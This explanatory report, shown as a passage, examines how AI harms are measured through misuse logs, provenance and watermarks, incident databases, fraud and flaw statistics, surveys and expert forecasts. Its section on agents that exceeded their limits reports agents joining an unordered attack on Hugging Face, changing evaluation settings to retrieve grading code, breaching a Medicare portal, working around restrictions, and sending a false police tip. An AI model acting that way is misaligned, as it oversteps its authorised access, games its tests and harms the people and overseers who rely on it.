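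Saxe considers GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model that people widely accepted as able to carry out long tasks by itself. An attacker could fine-tune it to comply with any request and run it on eight high-end processors in a warehouse, and compressed versions would need less equipment. Saxe expects criminals without the hardware to buy access from those who have it, much as they already buy malware. He concludes that governments should worry less about keeping attackers away from hosted models, where staff can watch what they do, and more about getting good models to defenders.

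The argument establishes a motive, but not how many attackers have acted on it. One of Saxe's readers asked why malicious users had not taken up DeepSeek's V4 models in large numbers, since the models were already powerful. The reader suggested that large models are still hard to run, and that companies that run them for paying customers may monitor requests. Using an open-weight model through a rented service therefore doesn't guarantee secrecy. Neither does buying from a criminal supplier, who could keep logs that the police could seize.

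Later events only partly fit Saxe's argument. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre linked the rise in attacks in autumn 2026 to cheap open models, as Saxe would predict, but also to illegally resold access to hosted ones. Requests from a stolen or resold account carry someone else's name, which removes part of the risk Saxe describes. The spies in Anthropic's threat reports evidently thought Claude was worth the danger of exposure.

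Even partial displacement would distort counts of misuse. In this invented example, providers always catch a quarter of the attacks that use their models.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that use AI | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that use hosted models | 80% | 40% |
| Attacks that use hosted models | 800 | 600 |
| Attacks that providers catch | 200 | 150 |

The providers would report 25% fewer attacks in a year when total attacks rose by half. They would report the same fall if their safeguards had persuaded a quarter of the attackers to give up. They can't tell from their logs whether attackers gave up or moved to models that no one monitors. They could tell from a reliable count of victims, which would fall in the first case and rise in the second.

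Attackers with the skill and money to run their own model could leave hosted services most easily, so amateurs would make up a growing share of the attackers in providers' logs. A reader of threat reports might then conclude that AI mainly helps unskilled attackers. Stricter safeguards on hosted models would give attackers more reason to leave. A provider could then truthfully report a large drop in misuse of its own product while total misuse fell much less.

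### Tracing a copy or its output

*Provenance* methods are meant to identify where a model or a piece of content came from. If they worked well, investigators could tell which model had produced an abusive image, or which original model a criminal group had modified. Researchers could also report the percentage of cases that involved a given tool, instead of only calling it the "most common tool".

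One approach reconstructs a model's ancestry from its weights. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and usually changes them only a little, whereas separately trained models start from different random weights and end up far apart. A statistical test can therefore show whether two models are related, even if the person who uploaded the copy hid its origin. Casper and colleagues say that testing one pair takes little compute. But comparing 2,000 models with one another takes about 2 million tests, and a platform may receive thousands of new models a day. If the test wrongly linked one in 10,000 unrelated pairs, those 2 million tests would produce about 200 false matches.

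Existing methods also assume that each model has a single parent. People now often merge several models by averaging their weights, and nobody can yet reliably tell how much each one contributed. Distillation, or training on another model's answers, copies none of the weights, so comparing weights doesn't reveal it. Newer methods that compare models' answers may help. Any method that reads weights needs the model file, which investigators won't have if an attacker keeps it on a private machine.

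Developers can make a model's output identifiable with a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern. For example, the software might secretly divide the vocabulary into two halves for each word the model writes, and slightly favour one half. In ordinary text, about 100 of every 200 words would come from the favoured halves. Fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary texts of that length would reach 130 by chance, so anyone who knew how the vocabulary was divided could be fairly confident that the model wrote a text that did.

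The provider of a hosted model can watermark its text because the provider runs the software. Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip that step. A watermark for an open-weight model has to be trained into the weights, and Casper and colleagues report that common changes, such as compression, fine-tuning and merging, can make current versions undetectable. The *International AI Safety Report* update adds that people can remove, degrade or forge such signals with fairly simple methods. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person made something, and a forged one could implicate the wrong model.

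Few developers seem to be working on provenance. None of the technical reports that Casper and colleagues examined, for the ten widely adopted model families or for the image and video models, mentioned provenance methods. A related idea, *proof of training*, would let a developer show cryptographically that it had not trained a model on certain data. This still takes far too much computation for large models, and the proof would cover only how a model was made, not how people later used it.

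Even a watermark that survived every modification would help investigators less than a provider's log, which the provider can use to find the account that requested an image. Unless the developer marks each download differently, every copy of an open-weight model carries the same watermark, so anyone who has obtained the file could have made the image.

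## Incident reports and harm statistics

People can record a harm even when they can't tell which model caused it. Several public databases collect cases in which AI hurt, deceived or wronged somebody, mostly from news reports. Older statistics, such as counts of software flaws or totals of money lost to fraud, cover harm from every source, including cases where nobody noticed that AI was involved.

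### How a case gets into a database

A non-profit organisation runs the AI Incident Database, and anyone can send it a report. Human editors decide whether the report describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, and group articles about the same event under one number. The database held 657 incidents on 5 May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). By mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on its home page was 1828, which is close to the total but may not match it exactly.

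The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has automated the work of finding AI incidents in the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on the events that involve AI. Language models then sort about 1,000 of these events a day into incidents, where harm occurred, hazards, where it plausibly could occur, and unrelated news. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards when its newest entries dated from 16 September 2026, and about 19,565 when they dated from 2 December, an increase of about 33 a day.

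The OECD's list is ten times as long as the other partly because its rules are looser. The hazards it lists for 2 December include the Greek prime minister's talk to students about deepfakes and Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity. The OECD's software also collects articles about an event for only four days, so later coverage can create a second entry. One incident listed for the same day is Anthropic's training of Claude on pirated books, which had already led to a $1.5 billion settlement.

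The MIT AI Incident Tracker, sometimes mentioned as a third source, has no cases of its own. It uses a language model to label 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Severity ratings would be useful for estimating magnitude if people agreed on them. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated the same ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but this is a low standard.

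In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository. They removed hazards and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Only 2,872 were in either of the two collections with human editors, and the other 6,129 came from the OECD alone. Some duplicates probably remain, because the researchers told their language model to keep two records apart when a match was uncertain.

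### Why a count can rise

Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, told Booth that the rise partly reflected greater media scrutiny. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three causes that a raw count mixes together:

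recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

They describe the last factor as a series of six filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and pass that record to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If half of the cases reaching each filter got through, only 1.6% of all cases would reach the database (0.5⁶). If 60% got through each filter, 4.7% would reach it, so the count would triple without any increase in harm.

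Some harms pass these filters much more easily than others. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can spread on social media within hours, and the company may confirm it. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never be recorded, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton alone has contributed 902, more than half of the roughly 1,460 in the database around the time of that count. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), he describes how reports of faked election videos led him to search Kosovo's local press and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Some entries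 also concern older events, such as a 2021 wrongful arrest in Maryland that was among the 148.

The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The smaller share doesn't mean that AI has become safer. If incidents fell from 10% of 1,000 news events to 8% of 2,000, their number would rise from 100 to 160. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage, which could likewise fall while the number of reports on that theme rises.

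Dividing harm by use gives a better idea of whether a technology is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues did this for self-driving vehicles in the United States, whose operators must report crashes, and for American users who discussed suicide or self-harm with chatbots.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes of self-driving vehicles | 537 | 1,021 |
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million |
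| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of these conversations with such a response | 60% | 33% |

In both cases the number of harmful events rose while the rate fell. The crash figures are fairly reliable, although Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate part of the mileage. The chatbot figures are much less reliable. They extend OpenAI's data to every chatbot and are based on how often OpenAI's models failed in deliberately difficult test conversations, so 60% and 33% are probably far too high for ordinary use. The rate may still have fallen if the figures were exaggerated by a similar amount in both years. Mengesha and colleagues' simulation gives a 59% probability that use rose while harm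 per conversation fell, and a 32% probability that the direction is unclear.

### Estimating the cases on neither list

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their records. Researchers can apply it to any two lists of incidents.

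Suppose that one database has 200 cases of a certain harm, another has 150, and 60 cases are in both. The first database contains 60 of the second one's 150 cases, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all the cases in the world, the total is 200 / 0.40 = 500. In general:

estimated total = (cases on first list × cases on second list) / cases on both

The two lists together contain 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different cases, so if the total is about 500, about 210 are on neither list. Random variation alone would give a 95% range of roughly 420 to 580 for the total.

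That narrow range assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a case on one is no more likely than any other case to be on the other. Two databases that draw on the same news break this assumption. If 500 cases reached the news and each database picked some of them at random, the expected overlap would be 60. The estimate of 500 would then cover only the cases in the news. If only one case in ten made the news, the true total would be 5,000, and no one could detect the other 4,500 from the two lists.

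Missed matches push the estimate in the opposite direction. If the analyst recognised only 40 of the 60 shared cases, perhaps because the databases gave the other 20 different titles and dates, the estimate would rise to 750. This is a practical problem for the OECD's list, where one event can have several entries.

Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably share many of their sources. A capture-recapture estimate of the total number of incidents from these two databases would therefore tend to be too low, unless missed matches offset this. The MIT tracker can't replace the OECD monitor in the estimate because all its cases come from the AI Incident Database.

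A second list that didn't depend on journalists, such as hospital records or complaints to the police, would work better. Companies' own disclosures are another possibility, but Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the financial filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. US law requires these filings to describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, yet for half of the incidents, the company had not mentioned even that type of risk, before or afterwards.

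The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to public information. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but the filings of its parent company, Alphabet, included no such risk.

The databases also can't show how much harm comes from open-weight models. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, according to Booth. When a scam video circulates on Facebook, reporters name Facebook's owner, Meta, but usually can't find out which tool made the video. This matters more as generated media makes up a larger share of reported incidents. Systems for producing video, voices or images now account for around half, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

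### Agents that exceeded their limits

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases in which their own agents had acted without authorisation. The best documented is the break-in at Hugging Face in July, which began during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code.

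In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam,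 according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

| What happened | When | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal | June | The Australian government learned in September |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July | METR published its findings in August |
| Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | About two months later; Anthropic's public review followed on 9 October |
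| Agents in a test by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation | Late October | The AI Incident Database lists a public report dated 15 November |

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Some of these may already be in the table, so adding the two counts together could count them twice.

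A single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. The July case showed that hundreds of agents can join an attack that no person ordered, which was reasonable to doubt before then. Analysts should now include such an attack in their threat models.

The 19 cases do not give a rate, however. If OpenAI's agents had carried out a million tasks in that period, the rate would be about one in 53,000, and with a billion tasks it would be about one in 53 million. The true rate would be higher if OpenAI had missed some incidents or left them out.

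The cluster in May and June may exist because OpenAI searched the records for that period more thoroughly, or because it had not finished investigating later cases by October, so it does not show that agents behaved worse in those months. With delays of two or three months, a count for the most recent quarter will nearly always be too low. Comparing companies is just as unreliable, because the company that searches hardest and publishes most will appear to have the worst agents.

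Most of these events took place during tests or internal work, where a company can review what its agents did. Even so, outsiders sometimes waited months to hear about them. If a similar event involved an agent running on downloaded weights, the person running it might never tell anyone.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Families have sued chatbot makers, including companion app companies, after relatives who had confided in the chatbots died by suicide. Many of the best-known cases involve teenagers. The lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several of these lawsuits. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding what caused the death.

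Saved conversations can show what a chatbot wrote to a suicidal person, so they are good evidence that a chatbot can respond dangerously, sometimes over thousands of messages. They are weaker evidence that the person would have lived if the chatbot had responded differently, because many other things affect a suicidal crisis. The AI Incident Database therefore uses cautious wording. In one entry, OpenAI "allegedly failed to intervene" in conversations before a Canadian woman's suicide. In another, GPT-4o "allegedly reinforced" a man's delusions before he attempted suicide.

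Simple totals of such cases are particularly unreliable. Atherton groups 11 of the incidents added between May and July under chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks. Five concern people who used ChatGPT before or around the time of violent crimes. Another concerns a teenager's death linked to an AI-generated video, and its title doesn't mention a chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a rise that came mostly from repeated coverage. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

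Even a complete count of deaths after chatbot use would not show how many of them chatbots had caused. Roughly 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 were typical, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some would have talked to it shortly beforehand, and a few of those conversations would make it look responsible for the death.

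By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause about 720 additional deaths a year, far more than the number of publicised cases. These deaths would be hard to detect in national suicide statistics, because the normal variation from year to year could easily be larger. If ChatGPT lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent about as many deaths, but incident databases would not record them.

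### Software flaws

Aggregate statistics avoid some of these problems because nobody has to recognise AI's role before counting a case. They also still count cases when criminals move from hosted models to open-weight ones. But they usually can't separate AI's contribution from that of other causes.

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

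The share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady, but the number has roughly doubled. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones, while the fewer than 50,000 flaws in 2025 would have included fewer than 700. The number may rise further, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws reported in the autumn.

These figures still don't measure harm. An exploited flaw counts once, whether an attacker uses it against one company or 10,000. The total also excludes attacks through older weaknesses. In autumn 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a rise in AI-assisted attacks that used such weaknesses.

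More recorded flaws can be a sign of better defence, because each repair makes customers safer once they install it. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, as Krebs on Security reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). But finding flaws is often quicker than fixing them. A VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Whether the surge leads to more attacks or fewer depends on how quickly that backlog shrinks, which the number of new flaws doesn't measure.

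### Money lost to fraud

Fraud losses are closer to actual harm, since somebody has lost the money. The FBI's *2024 Internet Crime Report* lists $16.6 billion in reported losses, up a third from $12.5 billion in 2023, although the number of complaints fell slightly. AI may have helped criminals take more from each victim. But the average loss per complaint would also rise if criminals concentrated on richer people, or if people with small losses stopped complaining, and the totals can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

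A case from Taiwan shows why it is hard to isolate AI's part in a crime even when the facts are unusually clear. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-cloning technology and took at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 people. The group had separate teams for finding new customers and getting more money from returning ones. The AI Incident Database counts the case as one incident, the same as a single faked advertisement. Fraud statistics would probably record it as romance fraud, with no mention of AI. Neither entry shows how much the group would have stolen with ordinary phone calls and text messages.

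To estimate what AI added, an analyst would need two further figures:

losses added by AI = total losses × share involving AI × share of those that would not have happened without it

Suppose fraud losses total $10 billion, 30% of those losses involve AI, and a tenth of the losses involving AI would not have happened without it. AI would then have added $300 million, but journalists could accurately report $3 billion in "AI-related fraud". The reported figure will grow as more criminals use AI, even if the amount that AI adds hardly changes.

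The losses AI actually added would also be hard to detect in the total. If fraud losses normally rise or fall by 10%, or $1 billion, from one year to the next, that variation is more than three times what AI added in this example. AI's contribution could grow for several years before anyone could distinguish it from ordinary variation.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether AI-assisted crime was becoming more harmful relative to the number of people exposed to it. They concluded that the public data were inadequate to answer this for deepfake scams or for cyberattacks on large financial firms. They could classify the trend for voice-cloning fraud only by using a rough measure of how many people might be exposed. Nobody knows how many people the criminals tried to deceive, partly because people who hang up on these calls rarely tell the police.

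## Surveys and expert forecasts

Surveys of the public can pick up harms that never reach a database, whichever model caused them, because many people who don't report a scam call would mention it if an interviewer asked. Researchers also ask specialists and practised forecasters about events that haven't happened, such as an epidemic that somebody starts with AI's help, but these answers can only be judgements, not reports of experience.

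### Counting victims by asking them

Bengio and colleagues found a shortage of data on how common AI-made scams and sexual images are. The obvious remedy is to survey victims. Suppose pollsters ask 2,000 randomly chosen adults whether anyone has used AI to make a fake sexual image of them in the past year, and 20 say yes. That is 1%, with a 95% range of about 0.6% to 1.5%. In a country of 50 million adults, it would mean roughly 500,000 victims, far more than any incident database holds.

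A few wrong answers could greatly inflate that total. If only 0.5% of adults were victims, and 0.5% of everyone else said yes by mistake or as a joke, the poll would show about 1%, and half of the people it counted would not be victims. The poll could also miss some victims, because people can't report an image they have never seen.

Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. "Has this ever happened to you?" will get more yeses than a question about the past year. "Do you know anyone it has happened to?" counts the same victim repeatedly, since if it happened to one girl in a class of 25, all 24 classmates could answer yes. Fraud victims often can't tell whether a voice was cloned, so pollsters would do better to ask whether a caller sounded like a particular relative but turned out to be someone else. They could also ask about failed attempts, which crime statistics mostly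 miss.

### Young people, AI companions and loneliness

In 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

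Gault puts the sample at more than 16,000, while *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) gives 15,925, a trivial difference. The sampling method matters more. In 14 of the 16 countries, Gallup used non-random online samples, which may over-represent people who spend a lot of time online, so the 33% is a rough guide to young people in general. The 33% is also a share of people and doesn't measure how much they use AI in this way. In an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Both figures could be right if many people occasionally treat a chatbot as a friend.

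The link between AI companions and loneliness has at least three possible explanations. AI companions may make people lonely, lonely people may seek out AI companions, or something else may cause both. For example, if isolated young people were both lonelier and keener on AI companions, the link could appear even if AI had no effect on loneliness.

| | Isolated | Not isolated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
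| AI companion users | 500, of whom 300 are lonely | 500, of whom 100 are lonely | 1,000, of whom 40% are lonely |
| Everyone else | 500, of whom 300 are lonely | 1,500, of whom 300 are lonely | 2,000, of whom 30% are lonely |

Within each group, users and non-users have the same rate of loneliness (60% in one group, 20% in the other). Yet a survey that didn't measure isolation would show more loneliness among users. Analysts can adjust only for causes they have measured, and a survey taken once can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Gallup's researchers say their findings cannot settle the matter.

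Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (*p* = 0.03), and the difference was still there two weeks after they had gone back to AI. They also met more people in person. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

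This experiment is much better evidence of cause, but it concerns a different kind of use. About 84% of the participants used AI mainly for productivity, not company, so the experiment doesn't explain Gallup's result. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers about loneliness. And a *p*-value of 0.03 would not meet the proposed standard of 0.005 for such trials. Still, the experiment points to a possible harm that a survey about AI friends would miss, because most participants weren't looking for a friend.

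### What forecasters expected of the laboratory trial

Surveys can't count the victims of an epidemic that hasn't happened, so the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asks people to estimate the chance of such events. It had an unusual opportunity to check their judgement while Active Site was running its laboratory trial of novices.

Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* how the institute surveyed 77 people before the results were known. Thirty were biosecurity experts, 17 were virologists and 30 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The respondents estimated how many people in each group of novices would complete all three core tasks.

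| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts were the second most accurate of the three groups. Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

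So few novices succeeded that the true success rates are uncertain, with 95% ranges of about 2% to 15% for the internet-only group and 1% to 13% for the AI group. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet-only group fits the data, but the forecast of 27% for the AI group is far too high. The superforecasters' 16% for the AI group also looks too high.

The forecasters were more accurate about AI's relative benefit. Their medians imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is just inside the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The virologists predicted this ratio better than the superforecasters did, with medians that imply 1.3 rather than 2. Parry and colleagues are right that the superforecasters predicted the success rates more accurately, but that doesn't show that they understood AI's contribution better.

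### From the laboratory to an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. An outbreak counted as major if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, a small change given that AI users in the trial had succeeded about a fifth as often as the respondents had predicted. Most respondents evidently didn't think the danger depended mainly on novices.

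Their answers about a future trial support the same conclusion. If 25% of AI users succeeded and 5% of the others did, a fivefold uplift, the median forecast of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Parry and colleagues describe this as a doubling. If half of the participants succeeded, the median forecast would be 1.3%.

One simple way to make sense of these figures is to suppose that a share *s* of the present risk comes from people whose success would rise in step with the novices', while the rest, such as laboratory accidents, would stay the same. A fivefold uplift would then multiply the total risk by

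(1 − *s*) + 5*s* = 1 + 4*s*

For the risk to rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, the share *s* must be one-third. The tenfold case gives a similar share, 37%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but the calculation shows what someone who accepts their numbers could believe and what a critic would have to dispute.

### The 2025 forecasts and a condition already met

An earlier study by the institute asked more directly about AI's abilities. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if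 AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting experiments.

Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied a risk of about 1.5% once a model reached that level. Yet when the institute surveyed forecasters for the Active Site trial later that year, the median was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted economic damage, which should have made the median slightly higher.

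The two samples differed, which may explain part of this. Another possibility is that people imagining a future test score also imagine that AI will be far more useful in practice, and revise their view when AI reaches the score without becoming that useful. A conditional forecast such as "1.5% if AI passes this test" is therefore an unreliable basis for a rule that takes effect when a model passes.

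Experts in the 2025 study also considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and put the risk there at 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if governments required the leading models to keep their weights closed, companies protected those models against attempts to bypass safeguards, and firms that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the experts judged them together, so the study doesn't show how much closing the weights would achieve by itself. DNA screening would also work against users of open-weight models.

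### Agreement without accuracy

In the second survey for the Active Site trial, the forecasts of outbreak risk fell within a much narrower range. Parry and colleagues suggest that seeing the result and each other's predictions brought the forecasters closer to consensus. Because they saw both, it is impossible to say how much of the convergence came from the evidence and how much from people moving towards the group.

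If every forecaster moves halfway towards a median of 0.3%, the range of forecasts shrinks, but the median is no closer to the truth. If the real risk were 3%, the group would have become more confident in a figure ten times too low. Agreement is stronger evidence when forecasters reach it independently. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a quantitative model to estimate the risk from lone attackers. The median forecasts of 11 reviewers were similar to the model's, but the reviewers could see the model's estimates when they made their own.

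Discussion does not always bring people closer to agreement. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described a project with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Their estimates barely changed after 50 to 100 hours on the subject.

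### Events too rare to score

A weather forecaster who predicts rain every day soon builds up a record. Forecasts of rare catastrophes don't work like that. Suppose one person puts the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.3% and another at 3%. A year without an outbreak is almost equally likely on either view. For the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, the number of quiet years *n* would have to satisfy

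(0.997 / 0.97)ⁿ = 20

which gives about 109 years. Telling 0.2% from 0.3% in this way would take some 3,000. The change in the median after the Active Site trial is therefore a fact about the forecasters that nobody will ever be able to check against outbreaks.

Researchers can instead ask whether people who do well on short-term questions share a view of the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tests this using a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions. Accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one of which predicted that nothing would change. Taking the median of the group's answers improved accuracy considerably.

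The same forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%, but it reached that standard that month. In the laboratory trial, forecasters expected too much of novices using AI. Since they seem to have underestimated AI's performance on tests but overestimated how much it would help novices, no single correction would work for all their forecasts.

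### How the question changes the answer

In Karger's evidence, the general public's estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on how the question was asked. Several hundred people first gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The institute then showed the same people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

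The lower answer isn't necessarily the better one. When the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left, so they may have meant only "very unlikely". At the time of the interview, the institute had not tested this on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities and would probably change their answers less. But even a tenfold shift would be much larger than the effects that Parry and colleagues measured.

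People also tend to overestimate how likely rare events are, and *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* notes that their reluctance to give extreme probabilities can carry over into group averages. Surveying more people does not correct an error if most of them share it.

### The case for stating a number anyway

Karger replies that governments rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. An official who lets a company publish a model's weights has assumed that the danger is tolerable, and if the official never states a probability, nobody can challenge it. Describing a risk only in words can also hide large differences in how likely people think it is. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

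*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* recounts that David Gray, a US general, later thought vague wording had contributed to the blunder of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Before the invasion, he had helped write an assessment that gave the plan a "fair chance", by which he meant that it would probably fail. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of vagueness on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. They found that replacing numbers with broad categories, like those that words such as "likely" express, made the forecasts less accurate.

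Those forecasts were about events that either happened or didn't within a period short enough to check. The finding supports writing "20%" instead of "unlikely", but it can't show that anyone could tell a 0.2% risk of an epidemic from a 0.3% one. For risks that small, numerical estimates are more useful for showing where people disagree than for working out who is right. Karger also suspects that people whose estimates of a risk differ tenfold might still favour the same policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm, and would like researchers to ask them directly.

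## Ways to get better evidence before and after a release

Forecasters have to guess at many figures that somebody could observe. Developers can release a model in an order that produces evidence before the last, irreversible step, and governments can make companies share what they already record. The methods below would each narrow a different unknown, and several stop working once a model's weights are public. (Larger trials would also help to measure uplift, and provenance tools could help trace a harm to a model.)

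| Method | Unknown it could narrow | Use once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | What people do with a model before everyone has it | None; every stage has to come first |
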